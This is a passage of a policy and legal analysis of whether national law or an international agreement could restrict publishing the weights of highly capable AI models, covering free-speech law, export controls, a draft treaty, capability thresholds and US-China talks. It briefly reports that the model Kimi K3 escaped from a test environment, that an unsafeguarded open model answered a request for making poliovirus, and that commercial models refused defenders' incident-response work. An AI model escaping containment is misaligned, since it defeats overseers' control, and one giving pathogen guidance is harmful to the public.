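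5. The weights stay private until the judge rules, which must happen within another 60 days.

The deadlines would be tight, because testing whether a model can help an amateur in a laboratory may take longer than a month. An understaffed agency might sue only to gain time. Some of the evidence would also be secret, since publishing a test for bioweapons knowledge could teach people what to look for. The judge could hear that evidence in private, but the developer's lawyers would need security clearances to respond to it.

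Current export law offers much less protection. If weights are speech, an "is informed" letter that blocked an open release would have many of the defects that the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion found in the 1990s encryption rules.

It is hard to predict how closely a judge would question the government's security claims, as two 2026 rulings on Anthropic show. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one version of the label as retaliation for the company's criticism of the government, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld another version, under a different statute, by two votes to one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic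 seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider. Neither case was about weights, but a developer contesting a licence refusal would face the same disagreement among judges about how far to defer to the government.

A duty to disclose information is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a licence requirement. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that the state could probably require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The judge treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose a product. That reasoning would not fully cover a duty to notify the government before a release, which serves a different purpose, but a developer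 who only has to send a notice can still publish without permission.

### Human-rights law outside the United States

Two treaties set the main international standards for free expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and through any medium. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses similar words and binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain and every EU country. EU laws must comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives free expression the same meaning as Article 10.

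Whether weights are speech matters less under these treaties than in the United States. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1990 that Article 10 covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content. In 2013 it accepted that running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, fell within the article, even though most of the sharing broke copyright law. It still rejected the founders' complaint because their convictions were a justified restriction. A court that took the same approach to weights would probably assume that Article 10 applied and go straight to the government's reasons for restricting publication.

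Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction is provided by law and is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a longer list of permitted aims and requires the restriction to be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that the restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate.

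The requirement of a basis in law means that developers must be able to tell in advance whether a ban on releasing weights above a capability level covers them. Published tests and scores would meet this requirement, but a criterion like the top-ten ranking in the Chinese draft probably would not.

The aims that can justify a restriction under Article 10 of the Convention include national security and public safety, but not protecting a country's lead in technology. Nor do they include a country's "economic well-being", which Article 8, on private life, does list. A government that banned releases mainly to keep its companies ahead would therefore have to defend the ban as serving one of the listed aims.

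Necessity is the hardest part for a government to show. The Human Rights Committee, the United Nations body that monitors the Covenant, said in 2011 that a state must identify the precise threat, show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression, and use the least intrusive measure that would work. A government could cite test results for a particular model, but a general claim that AI may become dangerous would not be enough. It would also have to explain why delaying the release, or allowing a version without the dangerous knowledge, would not work. The European Court of Human Rights usually gives governments some latitude on national security, so a ban based on good evidence would have a reasonable chance of being upheld there.

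Neither treaty forbids licensing outright. The European Court requires a tight legal framework and effective review by a judge, as it held in 2012 after a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites because of one page. Its best-known case on prior restraint is about *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired British intelligence officer Peter Wright. British courts ordered two newspapers not to print his allegations. In 1991 the European Court accepted the orders for the period before the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, but unanimously rejected them for the period afterwards, when the information was already public. A British ban on posting weights would face the same objection once the file, or perhaps one just as capable, was available from another country.

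These standards do little to restrain China and the United States, the two countries whose developers matter most. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main articles would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. An American developer challenging a ban would therefore have to rely on the First Amendment, whereas a French developer could go to the European Court of Human Rights.

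### Why a treaty cannot override the First Amendment

A worldwide ban agreed by the President and the Senate in a treaty would still have to comply with the American Constitution, even though the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. An American military court convicted her without a jury, under an agreement with Britain that let such courts try the families of servicemen. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try her. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or any other branch from the Constitution's limits.

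Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, but the full Court has since treated the principle as settled. It applied the principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on displaying signs critical of a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy in Washington. The government argued that the ban carried out America's treaty duty to protect the dignity of embassies, but the Court said that an interest does not become compelling just because international law recognises it.

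American negotiators already account for First Amendment limits when making treaties. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, a ban that the First Amendment would largely forbid. The United States therefore ratified the Covenant with a reservation refusing any duty to restrict protected speech. It could attach a similar reservation to an agreement on weights, but other countries might then doubt the American commitment.

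A treaty would not change the constitutional test, but it could still help the government meet it by strengthening the evidence. While foreign developers are free to publish comparable models, the government struggles to show that an American ban would prevent much harm. It would have a much stronger case if China and the European countries had agreed to withhold the same models and were keeping to the agreement.

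## Whether an international agreement could restrict publishing weights above a capability level

Governments have three plausible ways to agree to keep the most capable models' weights private: adding weights to the Wassenaar list, signing a binding treaty, or having the United States and China adopt matching national controls. The last is the most realistic, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest models and the two governments could act without waiting for other countries. But open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a ban would delay public access to a given capability only until a developer outside the agreement caught up and published its weights.

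### A new Wassenaar entry

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would first add an entry for the weights of models above some line. The list's general notes would still exempt anything in the public domain, so the members would also need a carve-out, perhaps like this:

> The General Technology Note and the General Software Note do not release weights specified by [new entry], unless the weights were in the public domain before the export.

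Restricting the publication of model weights above a capability level would go further than the Wassenaar Arrangement's members went on encryption in 1998, when they narrowed the exemption for retail programs but left the one for free programs unchanged.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, so Russia could block an entry covering model weights. Agreement on advanced technology has been difficult since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members introduced similar controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for a Wassenaar decision, and they could do the same for weights.

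Even an entry that every member agreed to would only require developers to apply for a licence. Each member decides its own applications, so a government that favoured open models could approve every one. China is not a member, so the entry would not apply to Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. It might still influence Chinese rules, since China's commerce ministry said, according to ChinaTalk, that it had referred to international practice when drafting its October 2026 controls. A shared definition of a covered model would be useful to the two governments even if the entry had no other effect.

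### What a draft treaty does about weights

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed published proposal for a binding treaty. It contains the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it.

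The draft mainly restricts training. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. The ban would have covered the training of two well-known open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

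A limit on training makes a publication rule less necessary because it prevents some models from being created, but it does not help with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and concede that stopping people from using those with public weights is not feasible. They instead propose limiting further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, which would prevent large improvements.

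The draft's hardware rules would also affect some published models. Any set of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, would have to be in a monitored facility. Even a compressed copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so anyone who wanted to hold the whole model in chip memory would need such a facility. Inspectors would be looking for illegal training, but would let people keep running existing models. A smaller model, or a slower set-up that kept part of K3 in ordinary memory, could run outside monitored facilities.

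The draft is much stricter about research papers. Article VIII forbids governments to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", including by publishing or teaching it. The restricted subjects include better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

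Scher and colleagues consider the research ban unfortunate but necessary. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and the limits on training would soon be too loose. The same reasoning applies to a ban on publishing weights, since a developer barred from posting a model could still post a paper that helps others build one. But in the United States, a ban on papers would face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a ban on weights, as Mark and Scher accept.

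A treaty that restricted only publication would be easier to monitor than one that also restricted training, because anyone can see a public upload, whereas inspectors have to look for secret training. But discovery would come too late to stop the weights from spreading. If a country builds a forbidden missile, other countries may have months to respond before it is used. By the time they discover a forbidden upload, thousands of people may have the file.

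### Matching controls in Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could restrict open releases by regulation, without a treaty, which would require a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would create a control-list entry for weights above the capability level and exclude them from its definition of "published". China's ministries would adopt their October draft but replace the automatic licence for open-sourcing with an ordinary one.

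Drafters of an agreement could start from the threshold of 10^26 operations, which appears in both the Chinese draft and the American entry that BIS deleted in November.

The United States and China would each worry about restricting releases alone. If Meta held back a model and Alibaba published one just as good, American companies would lose customers and the public would be no safer. Because releases are public, each government could make its restrictions conditional on the other's and check compliance every day. Checking whether the other government's capability tests were honest would be harder. Either government could also drop its rule during a trade dispute more easily than it could leave a treaty.

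Tech Policy Press suggests that Washington could gain leverage by requiring every model, open or closed, to meet US safety requirements to access the American market. According to the article, the United States now gives China little reason to cooperate because the voluntary US reviews apparently leave out open models. Market access is a weaker incentive for a company that gives its weights away, but Moonshot and Alibaba also sell hosted services.

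### What the clause would have to settle

A publication clause could be short. Here is one version, which would work in a treaty or in matching national rules:

An international agreement could require anyone in a Party's territory to get that Party's permission before making the weights of a covered model public for the first time, by any means. The Party would decide within 60 days, using tests set out in an annex, and would send the results to the other Parties before the release. A service that stores or distributes weights would have to remove a covered model within 24 hours of official notice that its release lacked permission. These permission and removal rules would not apply to weights that were public before the agreement took effect, or to versions of them made with less than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Anyone could publish papers, source code and descriptions of a model, and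 a developer could give covered weights to approved researchers who use them on secure computers.

The clause regulates the first upload because a single developer makes that decision, and the government can usually identify that developer. Hosting is the next best target. According to Tech Policy Press, people who want a banned model would normally get it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud, and a law can reach both. It cannot easily reach torrents, which let people download a file in pieces from one another's computers. The first LLaMA weights leaked that way in 2023. A ban on downloading would have to cover millions of individuals, and enforcing it would mean monitoring what they keep on their own computers.

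Under paragraph 2, the developer's home government decides. If other governments also had to agree, as the MIRI draft requires for training runs, Beijing could block Meta's next open model to help Alibaba, and Washington could block Alibaba's to help Meta. Because the home government may be too lenient, the other parties see the test results first. They should not need the weights. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, an international body's officials would run the tests, and governments would get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. A deadline for the decision and a right to appeal to a court would help the clause survive a free-speech challenge.

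**Weights already public.** The limit in paragraph 4's exemption comes from the MIRI draft and is about half of one per cent of the computation used in the largest Chinese training runs. A company could adapt a model to its own documents within that limit, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. The limit would prevent large gains in ability but would not make existing models any safer.

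Unlike the MIRI draft, Paragraph 5 keeps publishing papers legal, so the clause would slow the spread of finished models but not of methods. Outside researchers could study covered weights only if a developer agreed to share them, and some developers would refuse access to their critics. The parties could require developers to give access to a certain number of independent researchers, but every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of a leak.

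### Ways to draw the line

The definition of a covered model matters more than anything else in the clause, and each of the available tests measures something different.

A limit on training compute is the easiest to administer, because the developer knows the figure before training ends and inspectors can check it against the data centre's records. But a fixed limit allows more capable models each year as training methods improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP in late 2028 would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026. A limit of 10^26 would miss the later model, and lowering it to 10^25 might catch that model along with many harmless ones.

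A parameter count is even simpler, and anyone who has the file can check it. But it is the weakest indicator of danger, because developers choose a model's size and can get similar results from a smaller model by training it longer.

Leaderboard rank follows capability more closely, but it is relative. The top ten could all be harmless or all be dangerous, and a model drops out when others overtake it, even though its own capabilities have not changed.

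Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can do what the agreement is meant to prevent, such as help an amateur make a virus or break into a hospital's network. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability limit but chose a compute limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. This problem matters much less for a rule on publishing weights, because testers can examine the trained model before its developer releases it.

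Testers would have to remove a model's safeguards before measuring its capabilities, because some people who download it will do the same. They could still underestimate those capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to prompt the model. This is one reason the MIRI draft provides for continuing reviews. Rival governments may also be reluctant to share their best tests, because a good test of bioweapons knowledge is itself sensitive.

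The parties could instead compare each new model with the best one already public, and restrict only models that would offer new capabilities. BIS tried a version of this in its 2025 control, using training compute as the measure. The aim is sensible, but a single release from outside the agreement would raise the limit for everyone. Developers in member countries could also never publish the best open model unless the rule allowed some margin above the current one, and that margin would let them pass any level of danger in a series of small steps.

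The tests give very different results for Kimi K3. According to Uren, when Moonshot launched the model in July 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on Frontend Code Arena, a ranking for website programming. The table applies each test to the release of the model's weights later that month.

| Test | Limit | Does it cover Kimi K3? |
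|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Chinese draft | 10^26 | No, since Epoch AI puts no released Chinese model above this |
| Training compute, EU AI Act | 10^25 | Possibly, since the largest Chinese runs are at about twice the limit |
| Training compute, MIRI draft | 10^24 | Almost certainly, so Moonshot could not have trained it |
| Parameters, Chinese draft | 2 trillion | Yes, at 2.8 trillion |
| Leaderboard rank, Chinese draft | World top ten | Yes |
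| Dangerous-capability tests | None agreed | Unknown |
| Best model already public | The best open model before K3 | Probably, but an equal model released a day later would be free |

Tech Policy Press reports that K3 escaped from a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, but did not break into anyone else's site. This incident is a reason to test the model properly, but it does not show whether K3 could carry out a serious attack on request.

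The best design would probably combine two of the tests. A fairly low compute threshold would determine which developers have to submit a model, and tests for dangerous capabilities would determine whether they may publish its weights. Most developers would then know early that the rule did not apply to them, and a large model without dangerous capabilities could still be published.

### The EU AI Act's relief for open models

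The European Union already treats open models differently above a certain level. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

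The relief does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

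The relief also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not normally qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with many users. The second restriction would probably disqualify Meta's Llama licence.

The Act does not require permission to publish, so a developer that meets its duties can post a model far above the threshold. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. The Act's preamble says that early notice is especially important for open models because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

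An international agreement could begin with duties like these. They apply to any company, including a Chinese one, that places a model on the European market, and require it to look for dangers before it publishes the model. An agreement that went further would also need a power to stop the release when tests found a serious danger.

### How long a ban would last

The benefit of a ban depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months, depending on the ability in question. According to Uren, that figure comes from comparing Chinese open models from mid-April 2026 with two of the strongest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3 came out too late to be included and seemed to be a significant advance on the April models.

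Epoch AI's estimates vary more. In November 2024 it found that open models had trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average gap at about three months. The gap therefore seems to have been well under a year since 2025, but any precise figure would be unreliable. Benchmark scores may overstate open models' capabilities if developers train for the tests, and the calculation excludes closed models that companies have built but not yet released.

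Suppose the United States and China banned the open release of models at least as capable as the best closed model of 1 January 2027. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the first open developer would reach that level between May and August. If that developer were based in either country, the ban would stop it from publishing the weights, and the public would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to release a model that capable.

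Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how long that wait would be if training were halted. They expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and the next closest developer to catch up in probably a couple of years if both countries did. The wait could be shorter than two years under a ban on publication alone, because American and Chinese companies would continue to sell access to improving hosted models, and a foreign developer could train its own model on their answers.

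### A publisher outside the agreement

A single publisher can end the ban's effect at a given capability level. If a company in a country that has not signed the agreement posts a model as capable as the ones the parties are withholding, anyone can download it, including people in the parties' own territory. The parties could order websites and cloud companies not to carry the model, which would deter most businesses and some criminals but would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

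The parties would then have to decide whether to keep the ban on their own developers. Keeping it would hold back American and Chinese models that were no more dangerous than the foreign one, but lifting it entirely would let a single outsider set the limit for everybody. The sensible compromise is to lift it only for models that the tests show to be no more dangerous than the published one.

Preventing releases from non-member countries would work better, and restricting the supply of chips is the most promising way to do it. The MIRI draft sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between member countries and of denial for sales to anyone else, which also gives countries a reason to join. Chip controls would be less effective against a company that rented computers in a member country, unless the cloud provider had to ask about its plans. A developer could also move to a non-member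 country, so parties would need to apply the rule to companies that their nationals control, wherever those companies are based.

Article XII of the draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort to stop a country from developing superintelligence. This measure has no sensible equivalent for a publication ban, because bombing a data centre after the weights were uploaded would not delete copies elsewhere.

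### The case for restriction

The best argument for a ban concerns the few models that could help one person kill a great many people. After an open release, the developer cannot cut off that person's access, and users can remove the model's safeguards, in some cases within minutes. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The article does not report whether the answer would have worked, but an answer from a sufficiently capable model might.

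Critics of a ban usually object that bad actors would get the weights anyway. Supporters answer that laws against guns and child pornography also reduce harm despite being imperfect, because most potential criminals are not experts at hiding. Making a model hard to find would stop some of them. A delay would also give software companies more time to use closed models to find and repair flaws before every criminal had the same tool. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a ban that added a year would triple that time.

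This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Software companies can repair a flaw in weeks, but hospitals may need years to prepare for an engineered virus, which is the worst danger. A delay of a few months therefore achieves less against a virus. The delay would have to be much longer, which requires more countries to take part.

### The case for openness

Defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its July 2026 break-in because commercial ones refused, and Uren reports that the company did in hours what would usually take days. A hospital or a small country's cybersecurity agency might face the same refusals, and without a capable open model it would have to ask a foreign company for an exception while the attack continued.

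Open models also limit the power of a few companies, because they let new businesses compete without spending billions on training and keep down the price of closed models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open models every three to five months. The laboratories may sincerely believe that open models are dangerous, but they would also profit from a ban. Governments should therefore want evidence of the danger from someone other than these companies.

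Poorer states have perhaps the strongest complaint. Most of them depend on adapting open models developed by others, which also lets them keep sensitive records at home. If the United States and China stopped releasing open models, these states would have to rent access from companies in those two countries, and either government could cut them off, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

Countries without nuclear weapons raised a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its drafters responded by promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology. An agreement on weights could guarantee every member hosted access to withheld models at a fair price and help adapting them. This would address much of the complaint about cost, but it would do less for governments that do not want to send their citizens' medical records to a foreign server, or that doubt the guarantee would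 hold in a dispute with the United States or China.

How much these benefits count against a ban depends on which models it covers. A ban on every large model would eliminate most of the benefits and add very little safety. If the ban covered only the few models that failed a test of whether they could help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, it would leave almost all open models alone, including the one Hugging Face used, unless that model also failed. The cyberattack test would be harder to set, because a model that can analyse an attack well can often help carry one out.

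### The state of the American and Chinese talks

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI at three summits in 2026 without announcing any limit on open weights. In May, they agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two governments wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Taken literally, that aim rules out releasing those models openly, since anyone can download an open model, but neither government has said so publicly.

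In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that to set up the channel, both countries first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive AI rules.

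On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the most useful step so far for a future rule on weights, because the two governments could not enforce a capability limit without broadly similar tests. The exchange would not commit either government to act on the results.

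The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

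The two governments also disagree about what kind of agreement they want. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A worldwide treaty therefore has little chance while Trump is in office. Matching national controls would fit his position better, because each country would apply its own law.

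Disputes over chips could hinder an agreement. The Shenzhen meeting took place on the day BIS's new rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Beijing might offer to limit open releases in return for chips, but it would be giving up one of the main ways its companies win users abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
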